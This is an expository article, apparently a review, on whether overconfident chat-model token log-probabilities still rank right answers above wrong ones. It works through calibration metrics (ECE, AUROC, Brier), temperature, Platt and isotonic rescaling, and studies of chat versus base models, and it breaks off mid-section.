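# Overconfident token log-probabilities: what signal remains and when uncertainty can be recovered from it

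## How answer probabilities are read from a language model, and what overconfidence means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, so every answer has a probability. If that probability matched the chance that the answer is right, users could use it to judge the model's uncertainty. Many models built for chat are overconfident, however. They put nearly all the probability on one answer, whether it is right or wrong, so the probability overstates the chance that the answer is right. This matters because people act on confident answers. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a wrong prediction made at 95% confidence may go unquestioned, while a prediction marked as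 uncertain gives a person the chance to step in.

An overconfident model may still assign slightly lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its correct ones, such as 0.998 instead of 0.999. Researchers disagree about whether differences that small carry usable information.

### From scores to log-probabilities

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tests 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. One question is how nitrogen can pass directly from the atmosphere into the lithosphere, the Earth's rocky outer layer. The options are (A) lightning, (B) cellular respiration, (C) air pollution and (D) condensation, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply with only a letter.

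Given the text so far, *x*, the model computes a raw score, or logit, L(y; x) for each token y in its vocabulary V. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z;x))}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

In an invented example, the logits are 24 for A, 17 for B, 19 for C and 15 for D, and all other tokens in the vocabulary (such as a line break or the word "The") share 2% of the probability. Then A gets a probability of 0.972, C gets 0.0066, B gets 0.0009 and D gets 0.0001. Since only the four letters count as candidate answers, these probabilities can be renormalised by dividing each by the sum of all four. This raises A's probability to 0.992.

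Numbers so close to 0 and 1 are awkward to compare, so researchers usually work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Here A has a log-probability of −0.028 over the whole vocabulary and −0.008 after renormalisation, and C has −5.03 and −5.01. The difference between A and C is 5 in both cases. That difference is the margin, and it stays the same because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

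$$\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(b \mid x) = L(a;x) - L(b;x)$$

With only two candidates, the margin is the log-odds of the chosen answer. A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.9933 and a margin of 9 to 0.9999. These probabilities are almost the same, but the odds are about 150 to 1 and 8,100 to 1, respectively. If an overconfident model's outputs still contain any information about its uncertainty, it is in differences like this.

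Researchers also have to decide which token counts as the answer. Plaut and colleagues searched each response for the first capital letter followed by a full stop. If there was none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option. They then recorded the highest probability in the whole vocabulary at that position. If the search found nothing, they set the confidence to zero and marked the response wrong. Lettered options make it much easier to measure the probability of an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model that does not see the options first will spread its probability over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so no single number gives the probability of the answer.

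### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence here means a number attached to an answer and meant to track how likely the answer is to be correct. It is usually the probability of the top candidate. A confidence measure can be good or bad in two largely independent ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

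$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the predicted answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. No finite test set can check this at every value of p, so one sorts the n answers into M bins of similar confidence and compares averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin B<sub>m</sub> weighted by its share of the answers:

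$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank correct cases above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Transforming the scores without changing their order doesn't change AUROC. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* because the confidence that models state in words is often on a distorted scale, which would raise ECE even where the ranking is sound.

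The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always stating a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

Plaut and colleagues separate calibration from discrimination with a miniature case, a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. To put figures on it, suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and set beside it two other models with the same 70 correct answers:

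| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.199 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.299 |

The 0.9/0.8 model is badly calibrated, since every answer it scores at 0.8 is wrong, but it ranks perfectly because it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. The model with a constant 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The model in the last row is sharply overconfident, meaning that it puts nearly all the probability on one candidate, far more than its accuracy warrants. Its ranking is still perfect, although its Brier score is worse than that of a constant 0.5.

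ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. If both scores of the 0.9/0.8 model fell into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.87 against an accuracy of 0.70, and ECE would drop from 0.31 to 0.17, because underconfidence on right answers would offset part of the overconfidence on wrong ones. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions, which is more informative when most scores fall in the top few per cent of the scale.

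The uses of a confidence score depend on which of the two properties it has. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering then raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is two thirds when c is 2. A calibrated model's probabilities can be compared with this threshold directly. The 0.999/0.998 model would answer every question under the same rule and score 70 − 60 = 10 points. It would score 70 with a threshold of 0.9985, but finding that threshold requires labelled examples because the probabilities alone don't reveal it.

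### Three comparisons under one name

A claim that log-probabilities "discriminate" can refer to three different comparisons, and success at one of them does not imply success at the others.

We can rank the candidate answers to a single question by score, for example by checking whether A scores above C. This ranking determines which answer the model gives, and therefore its accuracy. But a model could rank the options correctly on four out of five questions with the same margin every time, and the margins would then not help identify the question it got wrong. Ranking options is also easier than judging whether any one of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a set of exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The model now had to judge whether any of the remaining options was right, rather than only compare them.

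One can instead rank different questions by the model's confidence in its top answer. Plaut and colleagues evaluated this ranking with AUROC, and a system needs it to decide which questions to pass to a person. A score can rank questions well by tracking how hard they are for anyone, with no information about what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues raise this concern about a classifier they trained to predict which questions a model could answer.

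The remaining comparison ranks repeated responses to the same question. Sampling with some randomness yields several answers, and confidence scores can be used to favour the better ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) studies a method that takes a majority vote over such samples and weights each vote by its confidence. A score that gave 0.95 to every response on an easy question and 0.55 to every response on a hard one could separate the questions perfectly but would not change the result of the vote. The paper therefore defines a separate measure, within-question discrimination, which is how often a correct response scores above an incorrect response to the same question. It found that this frequency rises almost steadily with the gap between the two confidence scores.

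A study can draw repeated samples without belonging to this last group. Del and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as a confidence score. They computed AUROC across questions, so their results show how well the score separates questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, but not which of its responses to the same question to prefer.

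### How overconfidence came to notice

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way classification. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that newer, larger networks were not. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a five-layer LeNet, an older design, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%.

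They attribute the overconfidence to the training objective, which rewards a network for putting more probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. This extra confidence is unwarranted on new images, but it did not harm accuracy: test error fell from 29% to 27% as the probabilities got worse. Dividing every logit by a single fitted number, a method called temperature scaling, was enough to reduce the ResNet's calibration error to 1.26%.

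Large language models at first seemed to be an exception. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, and calibration generally improved with size, whereas Guo's group had seen it worsen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect good calibration from this kind of training. If some simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would lower its prediction loss, and the model is flexible enough to carry it out, then ordinary training should already have produced it.

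The exception did not extend to models trained further for use as assistants. In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of their models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. These models appeared very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected the calibration on three evaluations. In the nitrogen example, this temperature would shrink the margin between A and C from 5 to 2 and lower the confidence in A from 0.992 to 0.82. The fact that one temperature worked for all three evaluations suggests that training had increased the margins by roughly the same factor and kept much of their order. The group warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature could fix. Training methods have changed a great deal since 2022,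 and much of the later dispute is about whether such distortion has occurred.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report made the effect widely known in 2023. Its two calibration plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the model's confidence tracked its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but not after. The size of the problem varied a good deal between models, however. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

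Newer models can still be sharply overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions. In the bin where the model was least confident, its average confidence was still 0.939, but only 55% of its answers were right, barely better than chance. A confidence of 0.939 would badly mislead a user who took it at face value, but it is still informative to someone who knows that it is low for this model.

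When a language model puts nearly all the probability on one candidate answer, the log-probabilities can still give usable estimates of uncertainty if their remaining differences separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Plaut and colleagues argue that they do, and that fine-tuning distorts the information in a model's probabilities without erasing it. A more pessimistic view is that training can push the scores so far towards the extremes (polarisation) that no rescaling can recover the uncertainty. Others doubt that a chat model's token probabilities ever measured confidence in an answer, because reinforcement learning, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) describes it, trains a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs.

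## What rescaling can recover from overconfident scores and what it cannot

Rescaling, or recalibration, means using questions with known answers to fit a function that turns each raw score into a new one, without changing the model. It can lower scores like 0.9997 to believable values. But if the score is the function's only input, two questions with the same raw score must get the same new score, even if the model is usually right on one kind of question and usually wrong on the other.

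### Two candidates

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its margins on two of them are 8 and 14. These correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.999999, which most users would treat as the same. Temperature scaling divides both margins by one fitted number T. With T = 6, the margins become 1.33 and 2.33, and the probabilities become 0.79 and 0.91. The model is still more confident in the second answer, and the difference is now large enough to act on.

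The ranking hasn't improved, however. AUROC compares the score s⁺ of a random correct answer with the score s⁻ of a random incorrect one and counts a tie as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order and any ties, so AUROC can't change. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out, a selective prediction system that answers a fixed share of questions, starting with the most confident, also accepts exactly the same cases as before, so its accuracy on them stays the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) concludes that better selection needs scores that separate easy cases from hard ones, which better-calibrated versions of the old scores don't provide.

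Temperature scaling doesn't require the logits themselves. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that log-probabilities give an identical result, because dividing the logits by T amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising:

$$p_i \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This helps anyone who can see a model's log-probabilities but not its logits, unless rounding has already turned both scores into 1. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 multiplied log-odds by a fitted slope to test whether binary forecasts were calibrated. He took a slope below 1, which corresponds to a temperature above 1, to mean that the "probabilities vary too much".

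The usual way to choose T is to find the value that gives the correct answers in a labelled sample the highest likelihood. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this problem has a single best solution as long as the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit pushes T towards zero, and the recalibrated model becomes more overconfident than the original. This is a risk when the model is accurate and the sample is small. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time will answer every question correctly in about 36% of 20-question samples. One remedy Mattei and Loureiro describe is to forbid temperatures below 1.

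### Three or more candidates

When there are more than two candidates, the probability of the top one depends on its margin over every rival. Writing those margins as m₁, m₂ and so on, the top probability at temperature T is

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j/T}}$$

Changing the temperature can reverse which of two questions a model looks more confident on. In this example, each question has four options. On the first question, the top answer leads the other three options by margins of 4, 40 and 40. On the second, it leads each of them by 6. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.982 and 0.993, so the model looks more confident on the second question. At T = 4 they are 0.73 and 0.60, so it looks more confident on the first. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.8.

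This happens because the closest rival dominates the sum at low temperatures, while more distant rivals also contribute at high ones. As T grows, the ranking approaches one based on the average margin, which is 28 for the question with one close rival and 6 for the other. Recalibrating a multiple-choice test with one temperature can therefore raise or lower AUROC across questions. It can't change which option comes first within a question, so accuracy stays the same. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes such reordering as possible but rare, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* describes the resulting gains in AUROC as small. Ranking questions by the margin over the closest rival gives the same order at every temperature, because dividing all the margins by the same number preserves their order.

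### A repair that needs an intercept

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.999, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.99, and only 25 of those are right. Overall accuracy is 70%, average confidence is above 99%, and ECE is 0.29.

The scores still carry information. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 1,125 pairs, the two tie in 850, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 125. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.74.

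The ideal correction would replace 0.999 with 0.9 and 0.99 with 0.5, the actual accuracies of the two groups. No temperature can do this, because rescaling cannot bring 0.99 down to 0.5. A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and dividing that by any positive temperature leaves it above zero, which keeps the confidence above 0.5. The maximum-likelihood temperature here is about 5.7. It changes 0.999 to 0.77, which is too low, and 0.99 to 0.69, which is too high.

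Platt scaling adds the missing piece. It multiplies the log-odds *m* by a slope *a*, adds an intercept *b*, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(am + b)}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes two-class temperature scaling as the special case where the intercept *b* is 0. In the example, a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −4.37 produce exactly 0.9 and 0.5. The slope is close to 1 because the two raw scores were already about the right distance apart in log-odds. Both were more than 4.5 too high, so subtracting a constant can correct them, but dividing by a temperature can't.

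| Scores for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.295 |
| Best temperature: 0.77 and 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.197 |
| Platt scaling: 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 |
| Constant: 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |

The choice of rescaling affects which questions the system answers. Suppose again that a wrong answer loses 2 points, so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of two thirds. With the raw scores, the system answers everything and scores 70 − 60 = 10 points. Temperature scaling gives the same result, because a confidence of 0.69 is still above the threshold. With Platt scaling, the system abstains on the weaker group and scores 45 − 10 = 35 points.

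The intercept has a different effect if the input is the log-odds of "yes" instead of the log-odds of whichever answer the model chose. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 8 on one question and −7 on another. The model answers "yes" and "no" respectively, and is more confident in the "yes". An intercept of −2 changes the log-odds to 6 and −9, which makes the "no" the more confident answer. The intercept has changed the ranking by confidence without changing the ranking of questions from "no" to "yes". It also turns any "yes" with log-odds below 2 into a "no". This is useful when a model is biased towards one of the words, but it means that Platt scaling preserves AUROC only when answers are ranked by the score it was given as input.

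### What the Brier score separates

The Brier score in the table fell from 0.295 to 0.170 after Platt scaling, although AUROC didn't move. Splitting the score into three parts shows where the gain came from. Group the answers by their confidence, so that group k contains n<sub>k</sub> of the n answers, all with confidence c<sub>k</sub>, and has accuracy a<sub>k</sub>. Let ā be the overall accuracy. Then

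$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term penalizes confidences that differ from the groups' accuracies. Resolution measures how far those accuracies spread around the average, and it lowers the Brier score because this spread makes confidence informative. Base-rate uncertainty is the Brier score from always stating the overall accuracy as the confidence.

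For the raw scores, the calibration penalty is 0.125, the resolution is 0.040 and the remaining term is 0.210, which gives 0.125 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.295. Platt scaling removes only the calibration penalty, which lowers the total to 0.170. No function of these raw scores can do better, because changing the score assigned to a group doesn't change the group's accuracy. A constant score of 0.7 is also perfectly calibrated, but it merges the two groups and loses the resolution, so its total is 0.210. The difference of 0.040 between this and the Platt-scaled result is the value of the signal in this example.

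If the model instead gets 36 answers right in the 0.999 group and 34 in the 0.99 group, accuracy is still 70% and ECE is still 0.29. Mapping the scores to 0.72 and 0.68 again brings ECE to zero and improves the Brier score from about 0.30 to 0.2096. But resolution is now only 0.0004, AUROC is 0.52, and the recalibrated scores are barely better than the constant 0.7. ECE falls by the same amount in both cases, so that fall alone doesn't distinguish them. Real models can come close to this second case. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) found that logit-based confidence often sat near 1.0 whether an answer was right or wrong.

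### The constant-forecast test

A constant forecast can also beat serious recalibration methods on published benchmarks. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on a vision transformer image classifier with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. Their deliberately trivial method kept every prediction but replaced every confidence with the accuracy measured on the recalibration images.

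The unmodified model had an ECE of 9.42%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 2.59%, and the constant reduced it to 0.18%. Accuracy was the same in all three cases, so the constant would rank first on accuracy and ECE alone. But it had the worst Brier score, computed over all 1,000 classes, at 0.275, compared with 0.227 for the unmodified model and 0.220 after temperature scaling. The constant also raised log loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct class, from 0.65 to 1.45.

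Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that reported little beyond accuracy and ECE, including early work on language models answering questions. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend reporting log loss or the Brier score alongside any calibration error. For overconfident language models, an equally simple check is to compare the recalibrated scores with a constant equal to the model's accuracy. If the recalibrated scores don't have a lower Brier score than the constant, recalibration has recovered the model's average accuracy but nothing useful about individual answers. AUROC is another check, since a constant always gets 0.5.

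### Isotonic regression and its ties

Platt scaling assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the log-odds. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It sorts the labelled examples by score and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. If a higher-scoring group is less accurate than the group below it, the fit merges the two and assigns them their average accuracy.

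Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC. Suppose three groups of 20 answers have scores of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, and 12, 10 and 18 of the answers are right. The two lower groups are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression gives both a confidence of 22/40 = 0.55 and gives the top group 0.9. AUROC on these 60 answers rises from 0.65 to 0.675 because pairs that were ranked the wrong way now tie. But the wrong order may have been an accident of the small sample. If new data contain 10, 12 and 18 right answers instead, the raw scores have an AUROC of 0.70 and the tied scores only 0.675. Ties also make selective prediction harder, because a system that has to hand over its 20 weakest cases can't use the rescaled scores to choose among the 40 that are tied.

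With more than two classes, the usual approach, as Guo and colleagues describe, is to fit a separate curve for each class against all the others and then renormalise, which can change the predicted class. In Chidambaram and Ge's ImageNet test, isotonic regression lowered accuracy from 85.14% to 83.82%. It also made log loss infinite, because a step function can assign a probability of exactly zero. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) mentions a variant that preserves accuracy by requiring the function to rise strictly, which avoids ties. A simpler option for multiple-choice tests is to fit one curve that maps confidence in the chosen answer to the chance that it is right, which never changes the answer.

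More flexible recalibration doesn't guarantee better calibration. On the 110-layer ResNet, where a single temperature had cut ECE to 1.26%, Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. With 100 classes, this meant fitting 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images, and ECE was 25.49%, worse than with no recalibration. Isotonic regression gave 4.99%. When they gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as with one temperature. Mattei and Loureiro add a theoretical reason for temperature scaling's popularity: of all the methods that apply a fixed linear formula to the logits, it is the only one that never changes the predicted class.

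### Where a single temperature falls short

Temperature scaling lacks an intercept, and it also applies the same correction to every prediction, even if a model is overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. Tomani and colleagues replaced the single temperature with a small neural network that computes a separate temperature for each prediction from its ten largest logits. On CIFAR-100 with VGG19, an older image network, ECE was 12.96% before scaling, 3.64% with a single temperature and 0.82% with individual ones. On ImageNet with MobileNetV2, a compact network, a single temperature raised ECE from 2.98% to 5.91%, while individual temperatures lowered it to 1.43%.

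These results show that the pattern of logits holds information about calibration that a single temperature for all questions can't capture. The new scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better, though, because ECE can fall even if that separation doesn't improve. Giving each question its own temperature can change how the questions rank by confidence, even when each has only two candidate answers, so the ranking has to be measured separately.

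Ambiguous inputs cause a different kind of failure. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies inputs that could belong to more than one class. For example, a question may have four options, of which A and B are each correct half the time, while the model gives A a large margin and treats B, C and D as equally unlikely. Raising the temperature moves probability from A equally to the other three. The best achievable forecast is 0.5 for A and one sixth for each of B, C and D, although C and D are never right. If the model has the same margins on clear-cut questions, where A is always right, that temperature lowers its confidence there to 0.5 too.

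The paper proves a general version of this for networks that fit their training data perfectly and whose outputs change little near each training example. Even a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities does worse as the overlap between classes grows, and with many classes it is no better than random guessing. In the experiments, a training method called Mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels, handled overlapping classes much better than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because it concerns classifiers that memorise their training labels, but the same mechanism does. A temperature can only stretch or shrink the differences a model produces, so it can't separate B from C if the model never distinguished them.

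The formulas above apply to a fixed set of candidates, whereas a temperature setting in text generation acts on each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token example that these operations differ for answers longer than one token. The first token is nearly a coin flip. The second is also nearly a coin flip after a 1, but almost certain after a 0. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 makes a 1 more likely at the start, so the second token is more often unpredictable. The uncertainty over the whole sequence then rises slightly, from 1.52 to 1.54 bits, although a lower temperature should reduce it. Recalibrating longer answers therefore requires scoring each complete candidate and rescaling those scores.

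### Improving the ranking itself

A better ranking requires a score that uses more of the logits than the top probability does. Cattelan and Silva (2023) searched for such a score using 84 ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. For some of the most accurate classifiers, the top probability was strangely poor at separating correct predictions from mistakes. EfficientNet-V2-XL classified about 86% of images correctly, but the AUROC of its top probability was only 0.773. Its error rate never fell below 5%, no matter how many low-confidence predictions were excluded.

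Their remedy, logit normalisation, subtracts the average logit from every logit z<sub>i</sub>, divides by a measure of the overall size of the result, and takes the largest value as the confidence score:

$$s = \max_i \frac{z_i - \bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Only the exponent *p* needs tuning, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough. A larger *p* gives the largest logits more influence. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting a temperature by likelihood raised AUROC to 0.811, choosing one for the best ranking raised it to 0.861, and normalising the logits raised it to 0.874. The network could then classify 55% of the images at a 2% error rate, with no change to its predictions.

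Such repairs helped noticeably in 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the others, the top probability was already about as good as any alternative. On VGG16, an older network, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.866, and using normalised logits instead lowered the AUROC to 0.855.

Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers with very high confidence tended to rank their answers well, while those with poor rankings tended to be underconfident, although they had expected overconfidence to harm the rankings. The poor rankers spread too much probability over hundreds of implausible classes, which obscured the differences between the leading candidates. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the margin between the top two logits, which ignores all other classes, already gave an AUROC of 0.860, so most of the available gain came from ignoring the unlikely classes. The temperatures that gave the best rankings were generally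 below 1, which makes confidence more extreme, whereas correcting overconfidence requires temperatures above 1. Better ranking and better calibration therefore required different temperatures. Average ECE was 0.13 for the original scores, 0.10 with temperatures chosen for ranking and 0.03 with temperatures fitted by likelihood.

This gives some support to the idea that extreme probabilities can coexist with a sound ranking, but the method transfers poorly to a short list of answers. With two candidates and a margin *m*, subtracting the average leaves logits of m/2 and −m/2. Dividing by their p-norm cancels *m*, so every question gets a score of 2<sup>−1/p</sup>, whether its margin is 8 or 14, and AUROC falls to 0.5. With four options, the method preserves the margins' relative sizes but discards their absolute size, so margins of 6, 6 and 6 get the same score as margins of 60, 60 and 60.

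## The view that fine-tuning distorts the signal without erasing it

Rescaling can recover uncertainty from a chat model only if differences in the model's confidence survive fine-tuning. The optimistic view is that fine-tuning stretches the margins between log-probabilities, often far too much, but leaves most of their order intact. If so, a chat model's confidence should rank its right answers above its wrong ones better than chance, even if the model is poorly calibrated. A tuned model should also rank its answers about as well as its base model does, and a simple correction fitted on labelled examples should lower its scores to realistic values. The main evidence comes from studies of multiple-choice questions, census records and content moderation.

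### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

Plaut and colleagues put 21,407 questions to each of 14 chat models in two wordings, which gave 599,396 responses. The questions came from five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exams in many subjects), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out whom or what a sentence refers to). Confidence was the probability of the answer letter. Only 0.3% of responses contained no recognisable answer. They computed AUROC separately for each dataset and wording and averaged the ten results, so being more confident on an easy dataset than on a hard one did not raise a model's score.

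| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Falcon 7B, the least accurate of the 14 models, barely beat guessing at ranking its answers, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, did best. AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83). Calibration error had no detectable relation to accuracy (the correlation was −0.21, which could easily be chance). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect more capable models to rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated.

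The trend has large exceptions. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757, so something other than accuracy also affects how well the scores still rank correct answers above wrong ones. Among the open models, AUROC correlated less strongly with size (0.58) than with accuracy.

The group also tested whether each AUROC differed from 0.5. For the ten most accurate models, 99 of 100 tests were significant at p < 0.0001, compared with 20 of 40 for the other four. But with up to 6,000 questions per dataset, such tests detect very small effects. Mistral 7B's AUROC of 0.540 on WinoGrande was significant, though it would be of little use for deciding which answers to check.

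Most models did poorly on WinoGrande, where AUROC averaged 0.579, compared with 0.666 to 0.719 on the other datasets. In one question, Neil tells Craig that he has to look after a child because one of them did it last time, and the model has to choose whether that was Neil or Craig. Plaut and colleagues suspect that AUROC is low because the questions were written to trick models. Some models were also close to guessing. Llama 2 70B got 52% right, where guessing would get 50%, which leaves few correct answers that weren't lucky guesses for its scores to pick out. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because SOLAR got 69% right and its AUROC was still only 0.551. The problem doesn't affect every model, since GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC was 0.777.

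### A threshold from 20 labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested whether the ranking was good enough to act on by letting the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 or 2. For each model, they chose the confidence threshold that scored best on 20 random labelled questions and applied it to the rest.

With a penalty of 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, although it abstained on 61% of them. Llama 3 70B rose from 35.2 to 46.5 with 42% abstentions, and GPT-4 Turbo from 60.0 to 65.2 with 10%. Falcon 7B improved the most, from −112.9 to −2.7, but it abstained 95% of the time, and a model that never answers scores 0, so its improvement is not evidence of a signal. A fairer test compares the threshold with both always answering and never answering. The threshold beat both for 9 of the 14 models.

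The gains were smaller when a wrong answer lost only 1 point. Llama 3 70B never abstained in that setting, so its score stayed at 56.8. Twenty labelled questions were nearly enough to set the threshold. Using half of all the questions instead raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 27.0 to 27.6. Ten questions were sometimes too few. Mixtral 8x7B scored 4.9 with a threshold chosen on ten questions, compared with 7.1 when it answered everything.

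The data from Plaut and colleagues establish only part of their claim that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. They tested no base models, because many did not follow the answer format, and relied on the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that base models are well calibrated. Their results show that some signal remains after fine-tuning, but not how much was lost. Measuring the loss requires testing the same model before and after fine-tuning.

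### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, made that comparison on eight pairs of models, plus GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. Their software package, folktexts, turns records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, into written questions. In the main task, the prompt lists ten facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and asks whether their yearly income was below or above $50,000. The options are labelled A and B. The score is the probability of the letter for "above $50,000" divided by the combined probability of both letters. Because models often favour one letter or position, the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the scores.

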